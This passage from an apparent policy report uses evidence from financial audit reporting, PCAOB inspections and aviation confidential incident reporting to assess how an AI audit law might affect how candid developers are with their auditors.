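Bentley, Lambert and Wang, whose study is also in Gold and Heilmann's review, found that managers who expected this kind of disclosure were less likely to hedge (use financial contracts to reduce a risk) and more likely to speculate. The effect was smaller if the report included a disclaimer about the auditor's role. A disclosure rule can therefore change business decisions as well as what managers say about them. An AI developer might similarly choose a safety measure because it will look simple in an audit report, even if a more complicated one would work better.

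Fuller reports may also make auditors less sceptical. In two German experiments, auditors who had to consider key audit matters showed less professional scepticism than those who did not. Supporters of fuller reports had hoped for the opposite. A less sceptical auditor is also less likely to notice when a manager is withholding information.

### What auditors and directors reported

In May and June 2020, after the first year of the new reports, the PCAOB surveyed the partners in charge of individual audits at eight firms, and 902 replied. Less than 2 percent said the rule had constrained their communication with audit committees, while 41 percent said it had improved communication, according to the PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020). Staff also interviewed 12 audit committee chairs and 10 finance executives at large companies. None of the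 chairs said critical audit matters had chilled or harmed communication with their auditors, and none of the interviewees expressed concern that an auditor had disclosed nonpublic information about the company.

The PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) extended the work to smaller companies, with replies from 920 partners at 18 firms in mid-2021. Among those who audited large companies, 41 percent again said the rule had improved communication with audit committees, and 58 percent saw no substantive effect. For smaller companies, the figures were 32 and 66 percent. All other answers, including that communication had become worse, made up only 1 or 2 percent in each group. In new interviews with 12 committee chairs and nine finance executives, most said the rule had not substantively changed their discussions with the auditor. Some had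 noticed a little more attention to the topics the auditor was going to publish.

Partners seemed willing to criticise the rule, even though they might have wanted to please their regulator. In the 2020 survey, 139 partners added comments, and about half of them said that critical audit matters gave investors little of value.

If managers had begun to hide a great deal from auditors, company accounts might also have become less reliable. The research in Gold and Heilmann's review gives no clear sign of this. In the UK, one study found that financial reporting improved after the change, and another found no significant change in audit quality. In New Zealand, one study found an improvement and another did not. In France, which has a similar rule, disclosures were associated with lower reporting quality after the first year, but the researchers thought this could be because these companies'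 accounts were harder to audit in the first place. These studies are weak evidence about candour because they rely on rough signs of manipulation, such as profits that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain, and because managers might have become more careful with their accounts while becoming less open with their auditors.

### How both results can be true

In the surveys, partners answered a question about their communication with directors, while the experiment by Cade and Hodge measured what managers told auditors, which happens one step earlier. A manager could keep quiet about a doubtful sales forecast, and the partner could still communicate well with the audit committee about other matters.

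The partner would also have no way of knowing whether executives had held something back. The executives would know, but the PCAOB interviewed only 19 of them across the two rounds, and the first ten worked for companies whose audits it had selected for inspection. An executive who had kept something from the auditor would be unlikely to admit it to the auditor's regulator. The interviews are better evidence of whether executives were worried about what auditors had published, because they had little reason to hide that worry.

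But the lack of worry may simply be because the real reports were quite mild. Griffith and colleagues gathered interviews and questionnaires from 30 senior auditors who had put the rule into practice. Firms ran trial versions in 2017 and 2018, and auditors showed clients drafts well before publication. Clients had been nervous about an auditor writing freely in their annual report, but calmed down when they saw the drafts. One auditor recalled clients realising that there was "not a whole lot of proprietary information being shared".

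The firms' instructions helped keep it that way. One partner described a writing guide that steered auditors towards describing what they had done and away from giving new information or stating conclusions. Published critical audit matters may therefore resemble the procedures-only report that did little harm in the experiment. If so, the surveys show that managers and directors can tolerate cautious disclosure, but they are much weaker evidence about a report that has to describe what a company did wrong.

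This seems a better explanation than the general difference between laboratory experiments and real companies, though that difference must matter too, since real managers have legal duties and auditors who can make trouble for them. An anonymous survey asking managers what they have stopped telling their auditors would help separate the two explanations.

### Thinner reports

Auditors have also reported fewer critical audit matters over time. Large companies' reports averaged 1.69 in the first year, 1.61 in the second and 1.43 in the third, a total fall of about one matter for every four reports. The PCAOB's data for the third year run only to May 2022. At smaller companies, the average fell from 1.23 in the first year to 1.12 in the second.

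A study by Mary Durkin, Kristyn Calabrese and Kate Suslava, reported by CFO Dive, analysed 5,391 annual filings from June 2019 to May 2021. Auditors also gave less information about their procedures in the second year, with the steepest fall, 12 percent, in descriptions of analytical procedures. The researchers note that in the first year, companies with more critical audit matters had more volatile share prices around the filing date, and suggest that managers and auditors noticed. Suslava told CFO Dive that auditors, whose clients pay them, have an incentive to minimise these disclosures and "see what they can get away with".

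Some of the decline probably has an innocent explanation, since an acquisition or a new accounting rule can be hard to audit in one year and routine in the next. But the PCAOB thought that the pandemic and inflation might produce more critical audit matters, and it used its 2022 report to remind auditors that they must include every one that qualifies. Auditors may also have been trying to protect share prices from a risk that mostly didn't exist. The PCAOB's staff found no evidence that investors responded, on average, to the content of critical audit matters, and *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* also concludes that on average they gave the market no additional information.

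The interviews by Griffith and colleagues show that auditors were under pressure to say little from the start. One partner began with nearly 60 possible critical audit matters, looked closely at about 15 and reported two. Another cut six to two, partly because the average at the time was 1.85 and two "felt about right". Of the auditors interviewed, 97 percent wanted their reports to resemble everyone else's, and 76 percent thought reporting no critical audit matters was taboo. One auditor described an audit where everyone would have been comfortable reporting none, but they reported one to avoid attention from the PCAOB. A partner in one firm's national office admitted that auditors sometimes made a matter look like one at a similar company when it was "not directly on point".

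Publication may therefore have reduced candor in the report more than in the conversation. Auditors could discuss dozens of subjects frankly with a client, show the client a draft, and publish a carefully worded page about one or two of them, so neither side had much need to be guarded in private. The evidence about the conversations is weaker, though, because it comes from participants' own accounts, whereas anyone can count the critical audit matters in published reports.

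Some of what auditors left out may still have reached the public through companies' own disclosures. In the 2020 survey, 39 percent of partners said the company had changed its disclosures because of critical audit matters, and about a quarter said so in 2021. Most of the changes in 2021 added detail or adjusted the wording slightly. When auditors tell a client early what the report will discuss, the client has time to explain it first.

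Fuller audit reports don't inevitably become less informative over time. UK auditors described four risks on average in their first year of fuller reports, and the UK regulator found that most descriptions were better tailored to the company in the second year. An association of investment managers gave awards for the clearest and most innovative reports. One commenter told the PCAOB that UK companies also had to start changing auditors periodically around the same time, which may have given audit firms a reason to stand out. Illinois could benefit from similar attention, since a developer's customers and critics are likely to read the first reports closely.

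An Illinois auditor can't leave out a material deviation but has to decide what counts as material, and developers will probably press hardest on that decision. Only a handful of reports will come out each year, so a developer with an unusually long list of deviations will be easy to spot. Its auditor may feel the same pressure to stay close to the average as the financial auditors did.

### Refusing a clean opinion

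The PCAOB expected managers to stay candid mainly because an auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court had relied on the same reason in *U.S. v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984), a case about whether the government could read an auditor's private papers.

In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began a routine tax audit of Amerada Hess. It found $7,830 of questionable payments, opened a criminal investigation and demanded the files of Arthur Young, the firm that audited the company's accounts. The files included tax accrual workpapers, in which an auditor estimates how much more tax a company might owe if the IRS challenged the doubtful parts of its return. These papers can record staff interviews and the auditor's view of the worst case, so they show where a tax return is weakest. Amerada told Arthur Young not to hand them over.

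An appeals court protected the workpapers from the IRS because it feared that companies would otherwise stop being frank with their auditors, and that investors would then get less reliable accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Congress had given the IRS broad power to demand documents, and that an auditor is a "public watchdog" with duties to investors, not a confidential adviser like a lawyer.

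On candour, the Court reasoned that an auditor can't simply accept a company's word about its tax reserves. If managers' reluctance to disclose something limited the audit, the auditor would have to give a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except for a stated problem), an adverse opinion (they are not fair) or a disclaimer (the auditor cannot tell). The Court thought responsible managers would not risk any of these to protect a doubtful item on an old tax return. It added that secrecy could damage trust in audits, because investors might see the auditor as the company's advocate.

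This argument is sensible, but the Court offered no data on how managers behave. It also accepted that the public benefits when companies disclose everything to their accountants, and left Congress to balance that benefit against the needs of the tax authorities. Later experience isn't a strong test either, because the IRS already had a policy of requesting these papers only in unusual circumstances. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Textron Inc. v. United States*, a later court filing, describes the same restraint. Companies could stay frank with their auditors partly because the IRS rarely asked what they had said, whereas an Illinois developer will have to publish a report every year.

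The threat is powerful in finance because the Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to have a clean opinion, as *The Merits of a Pass-Fail Audit Report* notes. Under the PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 28*, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricts the audit. Managers must also sign a statement that they have made all financial records available, and the auditor can't give a clean opinion if they refuse.

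In the previous section's model, losing a clean opinion is a very large penalty for hiding a problem. But the company faces it only if the auditor notices, so it protects compelled information much better than volunteered information. The penalty may also be too large for everyday use, because an auditor is unlikely to disclaim an opinion on a huge company over one manager's delay in mentioning one forecast.

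An AI auditor in Illinois would have a weaker version of this threat. It could decline to state that the developer had substantially complied, or say, when describing the information it reviewed, that the developer had withheld something. Either would embarrass the developer, but a developer does not need a clean audit to keep selling its models, and the fines are small next to its revenue.

Safety auditors could still borrow the signed statement from financial audits by asking senior managers, before the audit ends, to confirm in writing that they have disclosed every deviation they know of. If managers signed after withholding one, the company would have made a false statement, which the Act plausibly punishes even when it is made in private. The signed statement would do little to uncover a rerun test that an engineer knows about but has never mentioned to a manager.

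## Audit-firm inspections with delayed publication

The PCAOB also inspects the firms that audit US listed companies, so auditors, who normally question managers, have to answer an inspector's questions. It publishes the mistakes it finds in particular audits, but keeps its criticisms of how a firm manages quality private for at least a year, and then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. The PCAOB has delayed publication in this way since its first reports in 2004.

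### What inspectors look at and what they publish

The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients (six firms in practice) and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. In 2025 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech by a PCAOB Board member.

Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) choose many audits because they look risky, and some at random. They read the working papers, question the team that did the audit, and look at how the firm trains and supervises its staff. If they think something is wrong, they send written comments and the firm replies. The firm then sees a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it. After the PCAOB issues the final report, the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB,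 to review the findings.

Part I of the report covers problems in particular audits. The most serious go in Part I.A, which lists audits where the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. For example, accepting a company's revenue figure without checking that the sales records were complete could be a Part I.A deficiency, even if the figure turned out to be right. Since 2020, Part I has also included lesser breaches, such as failing to ask the audit committee about fraud.

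Part II covers criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning the policies and supervision meant to keep all its audits sound. Under Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, these criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them "to the Board's satisfaction" within 12 months of the report's date.

The Board chose to refer to clients by letters instead of names in Part I. J. Robert Brown, then a Board member, argued against this in the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. Brown pointed out that a company's directors may never learn that inspectors found its audit deficient, and thought that naming companies would do them little harm, since a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts are wrong.

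The two parts roughly correspond to compelled and volunteered information. Inspectors can establish most Part I problems from working papers, which the firm must hand over. They probably depend more on staff accounts to understand why the same mistake keeps happening across a firm.

### Why Congress wanted confidentiality

The Public Oversight Board, a private body that helped oversee auditors before 2002, told Congress that firms would not disclose documents that were likely to reach people suing them. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an industry group, quotes this complaint in a court brief. The complaint is fairly direct evidence that inspected firms held back information, but they were worried about lawsuits rather than publication, and they could apparently refuse to disclose it.

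John Biggs, who had served on the old board, asked Congress to ensure that firms could not refuse to open their books and that the information stayed away from "the litigating lawyers". Because Congress did both, it is hard to know how much of any later improvement in cooperation came from confidentiality rather than from compulsion.

Section 105(b)(5) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes inspection material privileged in lawsuits, so even when the PCAOB publishes a criticism, plaintiffs generally can't obtain the conversations and drafts behind it. The PCAOB can share the material with the SEC and state attorneys general, who must also keep it confidential. The Illinois Act gives AI developers no such privilege, so evidence that audit firms cooperate with the PCAOB doesn't show that developers would cooperate under that law.

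Despite the privilege, a 2014 ruling held that the SEC could disclose such material in its own enforcement cases. Morris criticises the ruling in *The Sarbanes Oxley Privilege For Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials*, arguing that firms can safely agree with inspectors' criticisms only if nobody can later cite that agreement as evidence of bad work.

The PCAOB said in 2006 that Congress had preferred "the correction of quality control problems over the exposure of them". It reported that the larger firms had responded as Congress hoped, working with inspectors instead of arguing with them. That is encouraging, but the PCAOB was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group of firms whose inspection results, including criticisms, were published immediately.

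The small model from earlier shows why delaying publication might help. With the weaker of its two auditors, certain publication raised the penalty needed to make telling the auditor worthwhile from 3 to 18. If the firm instead expects a one-in-five chance that the regulator will reject its repair and publish the finding, the penalty needed falls to 6. The firm also has a reason to do the repair properly, to avoid publication.

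### What counts as fixed

The public may wait much longer than 12 months. In an example from PCAOB staff, inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts in the summer of 2025, and the report is dated 31 March 2026. The firm then has until 31 March 2027 to address the criticisms in Part II. The staff assess its response and make a recommendation to the Board, and the firm can ask the SEC to review the Board's decision. The Board has historically decided between four months and three years after the firm's deadline, so a weakness in how a firm audited 2024 accounts might stay private until 2030.

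The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) lists five criteria for judging how a firm has responded to a criticism. Staff ask whether the firm made a change, and whether that change addresses the criticism, is well designed, was put into practice in time, and works or probably will.

*Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a 2026 PCAOB staff paper, gives examples from 34 firms. PCAOB staff looked favourably on compulsory new work papers, training that ended with a test, and experienced outside reviewers. They looked unfavourably on a course attended by only two of the seven partners who review other teams' audits, and on an unsupported claim that all of a firm's staff exercised due care.

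The PCAOB can accept a well-designed repair even if later inspections find the same kind of deficiency. This is reasonable for a firm that has made a serious effort and needs more time, but a criticism can then stay secret while the problem continues. Clients and investors can't check whether the PCAOB was too generous, because they don't see the criticism or the firm's response.

The PCAOB has used its power to publish. On 3 February 2025 it released Part II criticisms of 11 firms, including Deloitte and Grant Thornton (Thomson Reuters, 2025), and that September it expanded two more reports (PCAOB, 2026). These numbers are small compared with the 200 or so firms it inspects each year, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of firms that received criticisms and fixed them. The staff paper reports only that fixes for first-time criticisms are far more likely to pass than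 fixes for repeated ones.

Deloitte and Grant Thornton had each failed to satisfactorily fix quality control criticisms from four inspection years in a row, 2018 to 2021. Grant Thornton's problems included how it tested clients' controls and supervised audits. Deloitte's concerned staff who failed to report their financial holdings, which a firm needs to know about to make sure its auditors don't own shares in the companies they audit. Deloitte checked a sample of staff in four successive rounds and found that 26, 34, 25 and 20 percent of the partners and principals sampled had unreported financial relationships. Deloitte said it had begun a multi-year effort to improve its system, including new technology to spot conflicts.

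These staff also had to certify twice a year that they had followed the firm's independence policies. Some of those who broke the policies may have forgotten an account or misunderstood the rules, but having to sign a statement didn't lead them to check. AI audits that rely on signed statements could have the same problem.

The repeated criticisms are weaker evidence about whether publicity works. The PCAOB had already inspected both firms for 2022, 2023 and 2024 when it released the 2021 criticisms, so the release could not have influenced the firms' behaviour in those rounds. The prospect of publication was evidently not enough to get the firms to fix these problems within a year. A shorter delay might have put more pressure on them, though problems like these could take more than a few months to fix.

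### How auditors behave under inspection

Confidentiality does not seem to have made inspections feel very cooperative. *PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews of auditors of various ranks, collected between 2012 and 2017. Respondents saw inspectors as prosecutor, judge and jury, so the researchers compared an inspection to a trial.

Auditors in the study thought that inspections had improved their work, but also described defensive behaviour. They said that passing was so important that they tried to manage the impression they made on inspectors. They also said that they documented too much and thought less critically because they were ticking boxes. Some believed that firms now valued good audit procedure at the expense of good accounting.

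Excessive documentation can leave an inspector knowing less, just as withholding information can. An AI developer could produce a flawless file for every test it promised in its framework without mentioning that it reran one of them, and the amount of documentation might even reassure the auditor.

The study can't show how much of this behaviour came from publication. Auditors may worry about a bad inspection because it could hurt their careers, whether or not the public reads about it. Some of the remedies that PCAOB staff view favourably, such as financial penalties and consequences for promotion, could add to that worry. A firm might therefore keep a criticism private by adopting measures that make its own staff more guarded.

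Firms have also been guarded with their clients. The PCAOB can't tell a company's audit committee about non-public inspection findings, so the committee has to ask its auditor. According to Davis Polk's *The PCAOB Urges Audit Committees to Ask Auditors Tough Questions*, the PCAOB issued advice to committees after concerns that firms were declining to share important information or playing down their results. Confidentiality may help inspectors learn more from a firm, but it also lets the firm decide how much to tell its clients.

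### The sharp fall in deficiencies

Readers of inspection reports pay most attention to the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies. The PCAOB published the 2025 results for the six largest firms in August 2026, and all six had improved. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026) gives the numbers.

| Firm | Deficient audits, 2024 inspections | Deficient audits, 2025 inspections |
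|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO USA | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

EY attributed its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including more use of AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical. The combined deficiency rate for the four biggest firms was 26 percent in 2022 and 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. If that trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 14 to 17 percent, but it was 8 percent. The post puts the odds that EY's improvement was due to chance at 1 in 6,000. Inspectors don't choose all the audits at random, so that calculation can't rule out a change in which audits they selected.

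The post suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the Board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The reports on the four biggest firms were dated up to nine weeks apart, with EY's last, whereas a year earlier they all had the same date. The spread could mean that some firms persuaded the Board to remove findings from their draft reports, but the author acknowledges that this is speculation.

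Some evidence also suggests that the improvement began before most of those changes. In September 2025, months before the new members took office, acting chair George Botic said that early results showed fewer Part I.A deficiencies than in 2024 and credited the firms' efforts (*Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). But the PCAOB was already under pressure, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished it. In October 2026 its staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, Bramwell, 2026), but that is still the regulator's account of its own results.

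Audits probably improved, and the regulator's attitude probably also had some effect, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. The draft reports would help settle this by showing whether the Board removed findings that its inspectors had proposed, but they are confidential. The confidentiality rules that encourage firms to be open with inspectors therefore also make it hard to tell whether the regulator is being soft on them.

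This matters more when regulators and firms have close ties. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* found more than 160 employees of the four biggest firms on LinkedIn who had previously worked for the PCAOB, which then had a budget for 838 staff. Moving between the two doesn't prove favouritism, and former auditors may make better inspectors, but the public has little way to check inspectors' private decisions.

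### The 2026 reform plans

The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control systems and review individual audits mainly to check how well those systems work. In a June 2026 speech (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*), he argued that inspectors now draw conclusions about a whole firm from a limited set of audits, with little direct testing of its quality control system.

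Paying more attention to quality control could improve inspections but make public reports less informative, because the Act keeps quality control criticisms private for a year. Logothetis said the intention was not to make reporting less transparent. In *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, the Board member supported more attention to quality control but was hesitant to abandon the existing approach to choosing and reviewing audits, since that approach may have done the most to improve audits.

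Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Those assessments will be more useful if firms are frank in them. But in June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026). Inspectors might then rely more on firms' own accounts and have one less way to check them.

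Staff drafts from the summer, which the Board has not adopted, would divide reports into a public and a non-public section and grade findings by severity. The staff are also considering whether to publish the two sections on different dates, and whether they could legally reveal more when a firm fails to address a criticism. They propose a target of four to nine months for deciding whether a firm's fix is satisfactory, which would eliminate the longest waits.

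Under the drafts, public reports would also omit minor findings and, apparently, independence problems that firms identified themselves. The PCAOB can currently publish such problems. For example, when PwC's London firm told it about possible breaches of the independence rules, it included them in the public report. Omitting these disclosures would reward firms for volunteering information, but investors would no longer learn about a serious breach if the firm found it first.

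## Confidential reporting and published audits in aviation

Aviation authorities have rewarded people for volunteering safety information since the 1970s, and they still publish much of what they learn. They use confidential reporting systems, which accept reports of errors and hide or remove the reporter's identity. These systems resemble only part of an AI audit, because they deal with individuals who made or saw a mistake. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation safety, which is closer to the rest of an AI audit. Its audit results went from confidential to public between 1999 and 2008.

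### How the US reporting system works

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

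The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, they distrusted the FAA partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had helped collect for an earlier study of near misses. The FAA could also fine the people it was asking to report their own mistakes, or suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has aviation researchers but no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

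The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details so NASA's analysts can ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything in the report that could identify the reporter or other people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for identities, and a federal regulation bars it from using a report, or anything derived from one, to take action against someone. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

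The returned strip also serves as proof that the pilot filed a report. If a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and a controller tells the FAA, the FAA can investigate and formally find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove that they reported the incident to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The relief doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Reports about crimes and accidents aren't confidential either, because NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

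NASA keeps the people in its aviation safety reports anonymous but publishes accounts of the events. It puts selected reports in a public database, which users have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006, and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter that gets over 1.5 million reads a year. It has also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that might be able to fix a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA does not verify the reports, so they are raw, voluntary accounts, unlike an auditor's findings.

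The system received about 5,000 reports a year in its first three years, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected. In 2025 it received an average of 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. Some of that growth comes from airlines and other organisations, which can now forward copies of reports from their internal systems.

### Denmark's 2001 law

Danish pilots used to file incident reports that journalists could obtain on request and prosecutors could use. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), aircraft were coming too close together without anyone reporting it, because people feared sanctions, especially if they were partly to blame. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association described the problem on national television, and a parliamentary committee took it up.

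The resulting law came into force in August 2001. It made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report. In return, a person who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over the incident, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and makes it an offence to break their confidentiality. Safety investigators know who sent each report, and they interview the controllers involved in serious incidents.

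The best-known figures come from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after, according to a working group of GAIN, an international aviation safety network.

Most of that 65-fold increase probably reflects a change in what controllers had to report. All 15 earlier reports seem to have been about losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of those in the first year under the new law, so the like-for-like increase was about threefold. The other new reports included events as minor as small deviations and technical faults. Reports at skeyes, Belgium's air traffic control provider, also rose by 62 percent between 2015 and 2016, which its *Safety culture* attributes partly to an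 EU regulation that lengthened the list of reportable events.

*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, puts the increase in pilots' reports over the old flight reports at more than 75 percent. The government received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 870 of them concerned air traffic, which roughly fits Naviair's figure.

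Reports in Denmark almost certainly tripled because people began reporting incidents they would once have kept to themselves, since flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year. It is harder to say why they began reporting more, because Denmark had introduced a fine for failing to report along with the protections, and Naviair had set up a new investigation department, briefed its controllers at length and let them report electronically.

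When the controllers raised concerns about confidentiality and punishment at the briefings, Naviair told them that the media would have no access to the reports and that they would not be prosecuted. But the legislators also wanted the public to be informed about safety, so they required the regulator to publish statistics twice a year, based on reports with the identifying details removed.

### Airline programmes that lapsed

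Many US airlines run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). Employees send reports to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee is supposed to respond with training or changes to procedures instead of punishment. American Airlines started the first ASAP in 1994, and by the end of 2008 more than 70 US operators had nearly 170 programs.

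Each programme expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Pilots at Delta stopped taking part in 2006, and the pilot programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) says that all four disputes were about when an airline could punish a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report. The pilots' union at American accused the airline of disciplining captains for inadvertent lapses, according to NBC DFW. Both sides said they wanted the programmes back. Delta agreed to restore its programme in January 2009, and American did the same in March. Comair's mechanics left their own programme in 2010, and their union said it no longer believed anyone would ever run the programme according to the regulations (AIN, *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program*, 2010).

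After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people, a federal court ordered the release of the airline's ASAP reports. The judge held that Congress could have protected the reports but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation then called for such a law, but even at Comair, the dispute that ended the pilots' programme was about discipline rather than disclosure. The Foundation also gives an estimate that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants were subject to prosecution and penalties. It was campaigning for legal protection, so the figure is best read as a sign of how worried it was.

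The lapses show what pilots' unions were prepared to fight over, but not how much safety information the airlines stopped receiving. Counting reports would only partly measure that loss, because reports can fall for more than one reason. When ASAP reports dipped in 2025 at members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that fewer employees might be taking part, AIN reported.

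### Anonymity, immunity and non-publication

Aviation's confidential reporting systems usually combine several protections. Anonymity hides who made a report, immunity limits punishment for what it discloses, and non-publication keeps its contents from the public. An AI audit law could provide any of these without the others, so it matters which of them makes people more candid.

The clearest evidence for immunity comes from an FAA scheme for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency eventually abandoned the scheme because it was getting so little useful information. Eisenbraun got this account from testimony by John Winant, the president of a business aviation association, who was arguing in Congress for keeping immunity in the NASA system. The FAA had drawn a different lesson in 1975, when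 it wrote that people's willingness to report had depended significantly on whether it could keep them anonymous.

The move to NASA is better evidence that anonymity encourages reporting, or at least that hiding names from whoever can punish does. The FAA seems to have offered to waive penalties in its own 1975 programme, which attracted few reports. According to testimony at the same hearings, the number of reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over. But aviation organisations had also begun to recommend the system to their members, which could explain some of the increase. People may also have believed the promise of immunity only once NASA was involved.

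In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed keeping anonymity in the NASA reporting system but abolishing immunity. This was an almost perfect test of whether people would keep reporting without immunity. At the time, one person's report protected everyone involved in an incident. The FAA said this had stopped it from acting against airline pilots in 116 cases in 1976 and 1977, when it completed 324 cases. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

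Opponents replied that only about 3 percent of reports concerned possible violations. John Burton, the congressman who led the hearings, found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time. He also doubted that the average pilot would notice the difference between losing immunity and losing anonymity. The head of the airline pilots' union said that nobody would provide information if the FAA could then build a case on it, even though Bond's plan would not have allowed that.

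They reached a compromise that limited immunity to the person who reported and denied it to pilots with an earlier violation. The FAA could also complete its investigation and record a violation. In exchange, it wrote the ban on using reports for discipline into its regulations. Reporting has grown greatly since then, so the system did not need the broad immunity that defenders of that immunity had called vital. It is still unknown whether the system could have survived with no immunity at all.

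The case for non-publication is the weakest. NASA has published material from the reports since the system's early years, and people have kept sending them. Denmark stopped journalists from obtaining reports, but it introduced immunity and compulsory reporting at the same time. Publication rules did not change on their own in any of these cases. The cases suggest that people mainly fear punishment and being identified to those who can punish them. They give little reason to think that people mind strangers reading about an incident with the names removed. People would probably mind more if the names were published.

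An AI auditor could offer engineers similar protection while still publishing findings about the company. The auditor could leave engineers' names out of its notes, and the developer could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they disclosed. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because colleagues could probably work out who talked. The promise not to discipline may therefore matter more than anonymity at an AI company, and the ASAP disputes show how hard it can be to keep employees' trust in such a promise.

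### A pilot's slip and a company's audit

If NASA removes a pilot's name from a report about a confusing approach, other pilots can still learn to be careful there. An audit finding without the developer's name would be much less useful, because customers would not know whose model to avoid. Other developers could still learn from it, just as the crew of TWA 514 might have avoided their crash if they had heard about the earlier near miss. But readers might guess the name anyway, because there are so few frontier developers.

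The NASA system also gave airlines some anonymity. Before the aviation organisations agreed to support it, they had references to individual airlines and aircraft models removed from the database. This may have done little to limit what could be learned about human error, but it would have prevented passengers from using the early database to compare airlines. Customers can put pressure on AI developers only if audit reports allow such comparisons.

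Immunity is also harder to justify for a company. The US rules waive penalties only for inadvertent violations, so a pilot who deliberately skipped a required check would get no relief by reporting it to NASA. Many of an AI developer's most serious lapses would be deliberate. If a developer releases a model before finishing a promised test, somebody presumably chose to do that.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet that pilots do not. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, which argues for the NASA model, warns that these reasons may tempt organisations running their own reporting systems to suppress safety information. The FAA has a voluntary programme for companies, in which airlines and repair stations disclose their own breaches and the agency monitors how they fix them. In 2008 an independent review found that regulators and the industry unanimously supported this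 and other voluntary programmes, and believed that most of the information would not otherwise surface. However, companies that benefit from leniency were likely to say this.

### ICAO's audits of national authorities

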